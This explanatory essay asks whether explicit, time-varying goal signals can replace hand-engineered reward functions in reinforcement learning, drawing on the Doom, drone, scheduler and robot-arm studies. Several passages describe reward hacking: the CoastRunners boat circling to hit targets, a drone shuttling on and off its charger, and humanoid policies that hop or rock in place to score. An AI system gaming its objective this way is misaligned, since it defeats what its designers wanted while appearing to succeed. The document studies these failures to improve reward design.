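# Can explicit, time-varying goals replace hand-engineered reward functions in reinforcement learning agents?

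## What a reward function does and what a goal signal would change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical signal called the reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go and video games, steer balloons through the stratosphere and control robots. Usually a person decides before training what earns reward, and training then favours whatever behaviour earns the most, whether or not that person intended it. One proposed remedy is to give the agent an additional input, a goal, which can change between runs or during one.

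### States, actions and returns

At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a driving agent, its position and speed and the cars around it) and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number computed by the reward function. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Many tasks are divided into episodes, which are runs with a beginning and an end, such as one drive or one game.

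Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 at the first step and as about 3.5 ten steps later. Since chance affects each episode, the agent maximises the expected return, which is an average over the possible outcomes. A value function estimates the return still to come from a given state. For example, a car sliding towards a wall is in a low-value state before it has lost any reward. Many algorithms learn largely by improving these estimates.

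Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use a small driving example to show how reward values determine which policy ranks higher. A completed trip returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that completes nine trips in ten and crashes on the other has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above leaving the car parked. Driving ranks above parking as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash. Training will apply that threshold even if whoever chose the rewards never considered it.

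### Sparse rewards, shaped rewards and a boat

The simplest reward function gives 1 when the agent has done the task and 0 otherwise. Such a sparse reward is easy to specify but hard to learn from. *A tale of two goals* (2025) points out that an untrained agent rarely or never reaches its goal, so almost every attempt returns zero, however close the agent came. Designers therefore use a shaped reward, which also gives credit along the way, for instance for getting closer to the target.

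The added credit can change which policy is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described a form of shaping that does not change the best policy. The designer assigns every state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′. Ignoring discounting, entering a state adds its potential to the reward and leaving subtracts it, so the added terms sum to zero over a round trip.

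*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people take the object of the game to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. OpenAI trained the agent on the score, assuming that a high score meant a well-run race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players. The gap between what the score measured and what OpenAI wanted is an example of reward misspecification. The circling is an example of reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well without doing what the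 designer intended.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treats the targets as a badly designed shaping reward. According to OpenAI's slightly different account, the points were the game's own score, which the researchers adopted unchanged. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a designer who added a shaping reward knows where to look when it misfires, while one who borrowed a measure that usually goes along with success may not suspect it. With a reward only for crossing the finishing line, the boat would have gained nothing by staying in the lagoon, but an untrained agent would also have had very little to learn from.

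### How designers arrive at their rewards

The standard textbooks advise designers to reward what they want achieved and leave the means to the agent, but practice differs. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. This means writing a reward, training an agent on it, looking at the behaviour, then adjusting the reward and training again.

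They then watched 30 people do it. The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants assigned a reward to each of four conditions (hungry or not, thirsty or not). The available algorithms could all learn the task from a plain sparse reward, yet 97% of participants shaped theirs. More seriously, 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy did something other than the task in at least some layouts of the grid. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. Although each number looks sensible by itself, the best policy over an episode is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 at every step. Booth and colleagues attribute the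 error to how 83% of participants chose their rewards: they judged how good each condition was and paid little attention to how the rewards would accumulate.

Most of these "experts" were students with an hour to spend, and experienced designers may do better, but real tasks have many more than four numbers to set. In a separate experiment on the same grid, which did not depend on anyone's skill, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents then did the task. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). A reward function may therefore work only in the set-up it was tuned for.

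Published rewards have similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and found shaping in 13. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. None of the eight papers with shaping that they examined most closely discussed the kind of guarantee that potentials provide. For nine reward functions, they could compare the return of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven gave the car that crashed the higher return. None of the nine required safer driving than the reviewers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver of 16 or 17, though one came from a racing game, where that standard is irrelevant. All eight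 research teams that described their design process used trial and error.

More recently, researchers have handed much of this loop to language models, which write reward code, receive figures on how the trained policy performed, and revise the code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods. On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own reward, and the two people who rated the recordings judged all nine unnatural. Both raters also co-wrote the paper, so their judgement alone is weak evidence. But the paper also reports two hand-scripted policies that earned comparable scores, one by hopping backwards and the other by rocking in place, which is clearly not walking. Automation has made the search for rewards faster, but the search still needs a measure of success, and here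 that measure was a faulty reward.

### What a goal signal is

A goal signal is an input that specifies what the agent should pursue now. Training with one produces a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. The goal space is the set of goals a user can supply. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define a goal as a compact representation, which the policy takes as input, paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. That function is a reward function with the goal as one of its arguments, so a goal-conditioned agent still trains on reward, but the reward comes from a different source.

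Most often the goal is a target state. *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) uses a typical rule. A function f picks out the part of the state that the goal concerns, such as the position of a four-legged robot on the floor of a maze. The agent receives 1 if the distance between f(s) and the goal g is no more than a tolerance ε, and 0 otherwise. Such a rule for deciding whether the agent has reached its goal is an achievement test. The episode ends on success, so the return is always 1 or 0, and the expected return is the probability of reaching the goal in the time allowed. The same rule works for every position in the maze, so nobody has to write a separate reward for each, though the designer still chooses f, the distance measure and ε. The reward is also as sparse as any other reward of 1 or 0, and researchers have had to develop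 ways of learning from it. One is hindsight relabelling, which trains the agent on a past attempt as if the state it reached had been its goal.

Goal weights suit tasks that have no end point, where the agent can only do better or worse. The designer picks quantities to measure, m₁, m₂ and so on, and the goal is a list of numbers g₁, g₂ and so on that set how much each quantity matters. The agent then seeks a high value of g₁m₁ + g₂m₂ + …, so a negative weight marks a quantity to keep low. A delivery drone might weight speed heavily in the morning and battery charge heavily by the evening. The goal signal makes explicit the trade-off that a fixed reward function leaves implicit in its constants.

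A goal can also be an instruction in words, such as "fold the laundry". *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) observes that many different states can satisfy such an instruction and that a single state can satisfy several instructions. Most benchmarks instead use target states, such as coordinates in a maze, so a high success rate on them is weak evidence that an agent can follow instructions like this one. Instructions are easy to write, but according to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of how robots measure their progress on a task, they can leave out physical detail that matters in long tasks. A picture of the finished state supplies more of that detail but is sensitive to the camera angle and the appearance of the objects. Conditions written in code avoid both problems when a simulator exposes the variables they refer to, but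 those variables are usually not available in a real kitchen.

### Goals that change by episode and goals that change by step

In the standard set-up, which *A tale of two goals* lays out, the experimenter selects a single goal at the start of each episode and the agent keeps it to the end. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) puts the restriction into the mathematics. It treats the goal as part of the state and adds to the rule for moving between states the condition that the next goal equals the present one:

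P(s′, g′ | s, g, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if g′ = g, and 0 otherwise.

A warehouse robot that goes to a different shelf on each run has one fixed goal per episode. The goal can also change within an episode, as when an operator redirects the robot halfway to the shelf, or when the weight on battery charge rises as the battery runs down. The designer then needs a switching rule, which determines which goal is active at each step. The policy takes the goal g as input at every step, so a user can supply a new value at any time. But if every goal in training lasted until the end of its episode, the agent learnt to estimate value as if the current goal would stay fixed. Training did not reward it for staying where it could still reach other goals, and a switch may leave it in states it has never encountered. Success rates for goals fixed at the start are weak evidence of how it will behave in those states.

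### What goals are supposed to save

*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) credits the goal-conditioned policy to Leslie Kaelbling's 1993 work. In *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015), Schaul, Horgan and colleagues likewise added the goal as an input to the value function, changing V(s) to V(s, g), so that a single learned function estimates the return from any state under any goal. They trained it to generalise over goals as well as states, so experience with some goals can inform the estimate for a goal the agent has never tried.

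People who favour goal signals make two claims for them that are easily confused. The first is that a designer who can say what the agent should reach, or how much each quantity matters, need not write a reward function and tune it by trial and error. The maze rule supports this for mazes. But in the standard set-up, as Colas and colleagues note, engineers define both the goals and their reward functions in advance. The work saved therefore depends on how hard it is to write the test for whether a goal has been achieved.

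The second claim is that goals reduce misspecification. If a boat's goal is to cross the finishing line, it gains nothing by hitting the same targets repeatedly. This claim is about what the goal includes and has little to do with how hard the goal is to write, since a designer can quickly write a goal that leaves out half of what they care about. Neither claim requires that goals express something rewards cannot, so both are compatible with the reward hypothesis, the thesis that maximising a sum of rewards can capture any purpose.

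## The case for goal weights that change: a delivery drone and a Doom player

Arthur Juliani makes both claims with one small example in *Reinforcement learning for complex goals, using TensorFlow*, a 2017 programming tutorial from O'Reilly. A drone delivers packages on a five-by-five grid. It moves one square per step, an episode lasts 100 steps, and every delivery earns a reward of 1. Juliani trained the drone with Q-learning, which estimates the expected return from each action in each state and then takes the action with the highest estimate. The trained drone made about 20 deliveries per episode, or one every five steps, for an undiscounted return of about 20. Juliani considers this close to the most the grid allows.

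### The recharging bonus

Juliani then gives the drone a battery that drains a little with every move. If the battery runs out, the drone crashes and makes no more deliveries, so it has to recharge at a station on the grid. In principle the reward can stay the same, because recharging lets the drone make more deliveries, and the drone could eventually learn this through Q-learning. But it gets no reward on its way to the station, and the benefit of recharging comes many steps later. A designer who wants faster learning might add a bonus of 0.5 for each recharge.

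Suppose the station stays in one place and the drone can collect the bonus every second step by moving off the station and back on. In 100 steps it makes 50 visits, which earn 50 × 0.5 = 25. An episode of deliveries would earn 20, so the drone does better to shuttle on and off the station than to deliver. On these assumptions, any bonus above 0.4 has the same effect. Juliani describes this failure without the arithmetic, explaining that the drone learns to keep flying to the station because charging always earns a reward. The same fault kept the hungry and thirsty agent drinking at the water.

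Potential-based reward shaping would stop the drone from earning extra reward by shuttling, but the drone would still have only one behaviour after training. An operator who wanted it to save its battery for an afternoon would have to train another drone.

### Two goals and a threshold

Juliani's remedy is to replace the drone's reward with two measurements, its battery charge and the number of packages it has delivered. The goal is a pair of weights on these measurements, in that order. Normally the goal is [0, 1], so the drone seeks only deliveries. Whenever the charge falls below 30%, a rule switches the goal to [1, 0], so the drone seeks only charge.

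Sitting at the station is the right behavior under [1, 0] but gains the drone nothing under [0, 1], and the rule drops [1, 0] once the battery has recovered. Constant weights could not produce this pattern, because an extra unit of charge would add as much to the weighted sum at 90% battery as at 10%.

A designer could also write the threshold into the reward function by rewarding the agent for recharging only below 30%. Advocates of goals have a good reply, which is that a reward function combines what the operator wants with the signal from which the agent learns how the world works. That learning takes thousands of episodes, and it stays useful when the operator's wishes change. If the wishes are a separate input, the operator can revise them at any step and keep everything the agent has learned. The operator can then correct a badly chosen number without the retraining that a badly chosen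 reward would require.

Juliani reports that after 10,000 training episodes on each of four parallel workers, the drone delivered close to the maximum number of packages and episodes lasted nearly the full 100 steps, so it seldom ran out of charge. He shows no training run with the 0.5 bonus and none of Q-learning on the battery task. The drone therefore illustrates the argument clearly but hardly tests it, and most of the evidence comes from the method he modelled the drone on.

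### How direct future prediction works

That method is direct future prediction, which Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016) developed at Intel Labs for agents that play the first-person shooter Doom, and presented in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*. They object that in the usual set-up an agent receives a rich stream of experience but has to learn from a single number. According to a blog post by danieltakeshi, also titled *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, Koltun objected in a talk at Berkeley to the constraints that the standard formalism of states, actions and rewards puts on researchers.

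The agent receives two streams of input. The sensory stream, s, is the image on the screen. The measurement stream, m, contains three numbers that the game also shows to human players: ammunition, health and frags (monsters killed). The agent learns to predict only the measurements, because the methods of the time could not predict whole images and most of an image is irrelevant to the goal.

For every action open to it, a neural network predicts how much each measurement will have changed after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps:

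f = (m at t+1 − m at t, m at t+2 − m at t, …, m at t+32 − m at t)

Three measurements at six time offsets give 18 predicted numbers per action. One step lasts 114 milliseconds of game time, so the furthest prediction is for 3.66 seconds ahead.

The goal g is a list of weights as long as f, and the agent seeks to maximise

u = g·f

which is the weighted sum of the predicted changes. In the experiments the user sets only three numbers, one for each measurement. Fixed coefficients spread them over time: 0 for the three shortest offsets, then 0.5, 0.5 and 1 for 8, 16 and 32 steps. Every prediction counts all the change since the present moment, so a lasting gain made within 8 steps enters three times and counts 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2. The same gain made between steps 9 and 16 counts 1.5, between steps 17 and 32 it counts 1, and after that it counts nothing. The effect resembles discounting with a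 hard stop. Dosovitskiy and Koltun accordingly present their objective as a generalisation of the usual one, in which the reward is one possible measurement and exponential discounting one possible choice of weights.

The main Doom goal gives ammunition and health a weight of 0.5 each and frags (kills) a weight of 1. Before applying these weights, the program divides ammunition by 7.5 and health by 30 to put the measurements on similar scales. Killing one monster is therefore worth 15 rounds of ammunition or 60 points of health. Someone has to choose these exchange rates, as with the constants in a reward function.

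Training is ordinary supervised learning, the kind in which a network sees examples with known answers. The agent begins by acting at random and gradually shifts to the actions that its own predictions favour. It records what it observed (o, the image and measurements together), what it did (a) and which goal it had (g). Thirty-two steps later it also has the true changes f. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the regression loss, the sum of squared prediction errors over the recorded examples:

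L(θ) = Σ ‖F(o, a, g; θ) − f‖²

Here F is the network's prediction. The goal does not weight the errors, so the network learns from a wrong prediction about health even in an episode where the goal gives health zero weight. The network trains on observed measurements, whereas Q-learning trains partly on its own estimate of the next state's value. Researchers had long preferred learning from such estimates. Richard Sutton argued in 1988 that learning from them works better when a prediction's outcome becomes known only many steps later. Dosovitskiy and Koltun answer that his analysis assumed a single, sparse reward, and that a steady flow of several measurements changes how the two approaches compare.

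The agent computes g·F for every action and chooses the action with the highest value. The conference slides of Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2017), also titled *Learning to act by predicting the future*, give an example with five actions and one predicted change per measurement. The table shows each action's score under the slides' goal, and its score when the weight on health is set to zero. The three measurements are taken to be ammunition, health and frags.

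| Action | Ammunition | Health | Frags | Score under (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Score under (0.5, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +2 | +1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | +1 | −3 | +2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| C | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| E | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Under the first goal, action A has the higher score, 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3, so the agent chooses it. If the user then changes only the health weight, setting it to zero, the agent chooses B without any retraining. B gets two kills but leaves the agent seriously wounded.

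The table makes one simplification by keeping the predictions fixed when the goal changes. In the real network the goal is also an input to F, because the agent's health over 32 steps depends on its first action and the 31 that follow, and an agent hunting monsters will choose those later actions differently from an agent avoiding them. The network thus predicts what will happen if the agent takes a given action and then keeps pursuing a given goal. To make it useful for many goals, Dosovitskiy and Koltun drew new weights at random for each training episode. In one version the weights lay between 0 and 1, so more of everything was either good or neutral. In the other they lay between −1 and 1, so the agent also had to be ready to avoid frags or waste ammunition.

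### The Doom experiments of 2016

Dosovitskiy and Koltun compared their agent with three reinforcement learning methods of the time. DQN (deep Q-network) is Q-learning with a neural network. A3C, which they considered the state of the art, runs many copies of an agent in parallel and adjusts the policy directly. DSR (deep successor reinforcement learning) was a newer method that its inventors had also tested in Doom.

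The Doom agent played four scenarios. In Basic, its health drains steadily, and it has to collect health kits in a square room. Navigation moves the task into a maze and adds vials of poison. In Battle, the agent fights monsters in a maze while looking for health and ammunition, and Battle 2 has a more complicated maze. The figures show health at the end of an episode for the first two scenarios and frags for the other two.

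| Scenario | DQN | A3C | DSR | Direct future prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (health) | 89.1 | 97.5 | 4.6 | 97.7 |
| Navigation (health) | 25.4 | 59.3 | not run | 84.1 |
| Battle (frags) | 1.2 | 5.6 | not run | 33.5 |
| Battle 2 (frags) | 0.4 | 6.7 | not run | 16.5 |

The DSR result means little because DSR ran so slowly that it completed only about 10 million steps, while the others had 50 million. The advantage over A3C is large, sixfold in Battle and two and a half times in Battle 2. A better choice of objective does not explain this advantage, since all the methods had the same objective in those two scenarios, a weighted sum of ammunition, health and frags. danieltakeshi wondered why the comparison used plain DQN when improved variants already existed. That is a fair criticism of the DQN comparison, but it does not apply to the A3C one.

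The source of the advantage is less clear. In Navigation the agent measured only its health, so the 25-point lead there cannot come from having several measurements. Part of the advantage may come from how the network is built: it predicts the average outcome over all actions separately from the differences between them. In a version of Battle with randomly textured walls, removing that split cut the score from 22.6 frags to 16.5.

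Dosovitskiy and Koltun also ran an ablation in the same textured maze, removing parts of the agent to see what each contributed. The full agent, which predicted three measurements at six offsets, scored 22.6 frags. An agent that predicted all three measurements at only the furthest offset scored 17.2. Agents that predicted only frags scored 10.3 with all six offsets and 5.0 with just the furthest. They conclude that a dense stream of several measurements is a better training signal than a single reward.

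The results fit that conclusion, but the comparison changes both what the agent predicts and what it pursues. An agent that predicts only frags can pursue only frags, while the full agent also pursues health and ammunition, which helps it keep killing monsters. When Dosovitskiy and Koltun told agents trained on all three measurements to seek only frags, those agents also killed fewer monsters than under the mixed goal. Part of the drop from 22.6 to 10.3 may therefore come from a worse objective, and the weights on ammunition and health may serve much the same purpose as a shaped reward.

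The method also won a track of the Visual Doom AI Competition in September 2016, where programs fought each other on maps they had never seen. Dosovitskiy and Koltun entered it as an agent called IntelAct. An agent trained in the plain Battle maze had fallen from 33.6 frags to 3.9 when the walls had random textures, so for the contest Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained a larger network on many textures. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018), the organisers' report, lists 256 frags for IntelAct and 164 for the runner-up, Arnold, counting frags as kills minus suicides.

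Arnold is a useful comparison because its designers had done a good deal of reward engineering. They rewarded one of its networks for speed and penalised it for stepping on lava. They rewarded another for kills and for picking up objects, and penalised it for losing health or ammunition. It also learned from internal game data about whether an enemy was in view. IntelAct, a simpler agent with three measurements, outscored Arnold by more than 50%. But IntelAct's designers had hardcoded its choice of weapons, and no program in the contest came near a competent human player. A year later the organisers entered IntelAct again as a baseline, and it came third with 221 frags, behind a slightly modified Arnold with 275 and the newcomer YanShi with 273. By then they had also disabled crouching, a trick that had protected the original Arnold.

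The contest had one fixed objective, so it tested how well the agent had learned to fight but not how well it handled changing goals. The experiment with random training goals comes closer to testing that. Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained agents without telling them the eventual goal, then tested them on the main Battle goal, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. An agent trained for that goal from the start scored 33.6 frags. One trained on random weights between 0 and 1 scored 31.5, about 6% fewer, and one trained on weights between −1 and 1 scored 28.9, about 14% fewer. The last agent also ended its episodes with much less ammunition, 49 rounds against 83 for the agent trained on the fixed goal. These losses are small for an agent that can also pursue other goals, and they are the paper's best evidence for the advocate's central point, that an agent can learn how the world works before it is given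 a goal.

### Goals that stay fixed within an episode

In all of this training, the goal stayed fixed within each episode. The tests used five different goals, again with one goal per run. The slides label the network's goal input "Can change dynamically!", but these scores are little evidence of how the agent behaves when the goal changes during a run.

An agent trained this way acts as if its current goal will last. Suppose an operator sets a Doom agent to hunt monsters, with a rule that switches its goal to health when health runs low. Just before the switch, the agent still forecasts 32 more steps of hunting, so it may run into a corner from which it cannot reach a health kit. An agent trained on episodes that contain the switch could learn to allow for it, but the Doom agents had no such training.

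Juliani's drone switches goals within the episode, as the argument requires, but it has only one threshold for switching and moves on a grid of 25 squares. The station is never more than eight moves away, so a drone that plans badly for the switch will usually still arrive in time.

### Later uses of the method

Direct future prediction did not replace reward in training Doom agents. Koltun also co-wrote *Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which presents a system that trains agents on a single computer at up to 130,000 frames per second. Its Doom agents used a conventional reward-maximising algorithm, with a reward based on the game score and in-game events. When simulation is that fast, a dense training signal probably matters less, because the agent can gather enough experience to learn from a sparse one.

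Other researchers have kept parts of the approach. *Self-Adapting Goals Allow Transfer of Predictive Models to New Tasks* (2019) extended it so that the agent learns its goal weights. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), on communication networks that manage themselves, describes agents that balance several rewards using a list of weights, though none of the weights are negative. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) also predicted distant outcomes directly, but without goal weights. In *Beyond Myopic World Models*, they trained a network to predict what a simulated robot would observe up to 100 steps later, given its planned actions. For a humanoid moving at random, the network's squared error at 100 steps was 2.7, compared with 17.9 for a model that trained on at most three steps at a time and built its forecast in stages.

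The fullest later test of weights that change during operation comes from supercomputing. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *MRSch*, used direct future prediction to decide which waiting jobs a supercomputer should start next. Jobs compete for processors and for the burst buffer, a store of fast temporary memory, and the measurements are the shares of each resource in use. A formula resets the goal weights as the queue changes:

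weight of resource j = (Σ Pᵢⱼtᵢ) / (the same sum added up over all resources)

Pᵢⱼ is the fraction of resource j requested for job i, and tᵢ is the job's expected run time. The resource with the most outstanding work therefore gets the most weight. Over twelve hours of the most unbalanced workload, the burst buffer's weight moved between 0.6 and 0.9 without manual adjustment.

Li, Fan and colleagues tested the scheduler in a simulator, using a five-month record of jobs from the Theta machine at Argonne National Laboratory with partly invented storage requests. It cut the average wait by up to 48% compared with the other methods, and its lead was greatest where demand for the two resources was most uneven. This pattern is consistent with the changing weights being responsible, but the rival with fixed weights, half for each resource, also used a different learning algorithm. Isolating the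 effect of the weights would have required running direct future prediction with its own weights fixed at one half.

The paper's opening example raises the same doubt. Four one-hour jobs need 70%, 50%, 30% and 40% of resource A and 10%, 60%, 30% and 10% of resource B. A scheduler that weights the resources equally and packs each hour as full as it can starts the second and third jobs together and needs three hours. Running the first job with the third, and then the second with the fourth, takes two. The paper attributes the slower schedule to the fixed weights. But its formula gives A a weight of 1.9/3 = 0.63 and B a weight of 0.37, and with those weights the second and third jobs still make the fullest first hour, scoring 0.84 against 0.78 for the first and third. Equal weights do produce the faster schedule if the scheduler maximizes the total score over two hours instead of one, 1.50 against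 1.25. The scheduler needs to look further ahead, which an agent trained on a fixed reward can also learn to do.

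## The case for learning to reach goals without a reward function

With goal weights, the designer still has to choose what to measure and how to trade the measurements off against each other. Benjamin Eysenbach, Sergey Levine and their collaborators argue that many tasks require neither choice. In their view, a designer can show the agent the state to reach, for example with a picture of a block in a bin, and the agent can learn to get there from records of its own behaviour.

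### Learning from missed shots

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm for hindsight relabelling and gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the shot except that it earned no reward. An agent that receives the net's position as an input can also learn that the same shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

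The method needs a goal-conditioned policy, an achievement test and a rule m(s) that returns a goal that state s satisfies. If the goal is a position for a box, m(s) is the box's position in state s. The program draws a goal for the episode and the agent pursues it. Afterwards the program saves each step, with its goal and reward, in a replay buffer, a store of past experience. It then saves the same step again with a substitute goal, m(s) for a state that the agent reached, and recomputes the reward with the achievement test. The program trains the policy on steps drawn at random from the buffer and treats real and substitute goals alike.

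For example, an agent in a corridor of numbered squares might start on square 2 with square 6 as its goal and time for three moves. A move earns 0 if it ends on the goal and −1 otherwise. The agent goes left, right and right, and finishes on square 3.

| Move | From | To | Reward with goal 6 | Reward with goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Right | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Right | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |

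Under the original goal, every move earns −1, so the record doesn't show which moves are better. With square 3 as the goal, the last move earns 0. Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches its goal and γ = 0.9. Q-learning can then work backwards through the record. Going right from square 2 is worth 0, going right from square 1 is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, and going left from square 2 is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The agent therefore learns to go right from square 2 when its goal is square 3, although it began by going left in that attempt. After many such records with different end points, the network may also choose the correct moves for reaching square 6 before the agent has ever been there.

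Substituting the goal is valid because the goal affects which move the agent picks but not what the move does. Going right from square 2 leads to square 3 whatever the agent was trying to reach. The learning algorithm must, however, be able to learn from moves the agent chose while pursuing a different goal. Q-learning can do this because it values each move by the best move available afterwards, even if the agent took a different one.

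Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried the idea on a puzzle. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a random pattern. Forty bits have about a trillion patterns, so an agent acting at random will practically never see a reward. Deep Q-learning solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. A shaped reward that counts the wrong bits also works here, but someone has to design it, which may be difficult in harder tasks.

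### The robot-arm experiments of 2017

The main experiments used a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. In the pushing task, the arm keeps its fingers locked and moves a box to a target on a table. In the sliding task, it must hit a puck so that the puck stops at a target beyond the arm's reach. In the pick-and-place task, the target is in the air, so the arm must grasp and lift the box. The reward was 0 when the object lay within a set distance of the target and −1 otherwise. The learning algorithm was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which adapts Q-learning to continuous movements.

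In five training runs per task, DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states brought some progress, but only on sliding. With hindsight relabelling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly, where success meant finishing within 7 cm of the target, or 20 cm for sliding. It reached that level on sliding only when the substitute goals for each step were several states that the agent reached later in the same episode.

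Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train the pick-and-place task until they started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, though they later found this was unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeated the three tasks without the favourable start, and hindsight replay always failed on one of them, presumably pick-and-place. Relabelling can teach an agent only about states it reaches, so an arm that never grasps the box has no record of the box in the air to learn from.

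Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the sparse reward with shaped rewards that either penalised the object's distance from the target or rewarded a reduction in it. They tried rescaling the distances, clipping large ones and adding a term for moving the gripper towards the object. No agent trained on these rewards solved any of the tasks, with or without relabelling. They suggest this is because a shaped reward scores every step, while success depends only on where the object ends up. Another possible reason they give is that such a reward penalises the arm for knocking the box the wrong way, and some arms learned not to touch the box at all.

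This is good evidence against simple distance formulas but not against shaping in general. The formulas replaced the success reward instead of adding to it, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping did not apply to them. Andrychowicz and colleagues acknowledge that successful rewards for such tasks were usually more complicated, and mention a brick-stacking reward with five carefully weighted terms. Distance can also help. Durugkar, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning*, added a learned reward to hindsight replay and greatly sped up learning on several simulated robot tasks. Using the actual distance to the goal as a dense reward gave a similar speed-up.

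Andrychowicz and colleagues then ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical arm, with a separate network estimating the position of the box from camera images. It succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it in simulation with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations, it succeeded in five of five. Ten trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the policy could work outside the simulator.

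### Contrastive reinforcement learning

Hindsight replay needs no shaping, but it still computes a reward from a hand-set tolerance. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed that step in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that relabelling, which most researchers had treated as an addition to other algorithms, can be a reinforcement learning algorithm by itself. Their method trains a network to distinguish states that followed an action from states picked at random.

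Each training example starts with a state s and an action a from the replay buffer. To find a positive goal g⁺, the program draws a number k and looks up the state that the agent reached k steps later. It draws each k ≥ 1 with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, so it picks near futures more often than distant ones. With γ = 0.99, it looks 100 steps ahead on average. A negative goal g⁻ is a state that followed some other, randomly chosen state and action. In practice, the program uses each example's positive goal as a negative goal for the other examples in the batch.

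One network turns s and a into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and another turns a goal into a list ψ(g) of the same length. The score f(s, a, g) is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. Training minimises the loss

L = −log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) − log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a score into a probability that the goal is a positive one. The loss is small when positive goals have high scores and negative goals have low ones.

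This is ordinary classification, so the best possible score has a known form. Let p⁺(g | s, a) be the probability of drawing g as a positive goal for that state and action, and p(g) the probability of drawing it as a negative. If the program draws equally many of each, the correct probability that g is positive is p⁺/(p⁺ + p). Setting σ(f) equal to this fraction and solving for f gives

f(s, a, g) = log [p⁺(g | s, a) / p(g)]

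The rule for drawing k determines what p⁺ means. If Pₖ is the probability that the agent is at g exactly k steps after taking action a in state s, then

p⁺(g | s, a) = (1 − γ)(P₁ + γP₂ + γ²P₃ + …)

This is the discounted probability of being at the goal later. Since p(g) does not depend on the action, it shifts the scores of all actions equally, so the action with the highest score for a given goal also has the highest discounted probability.

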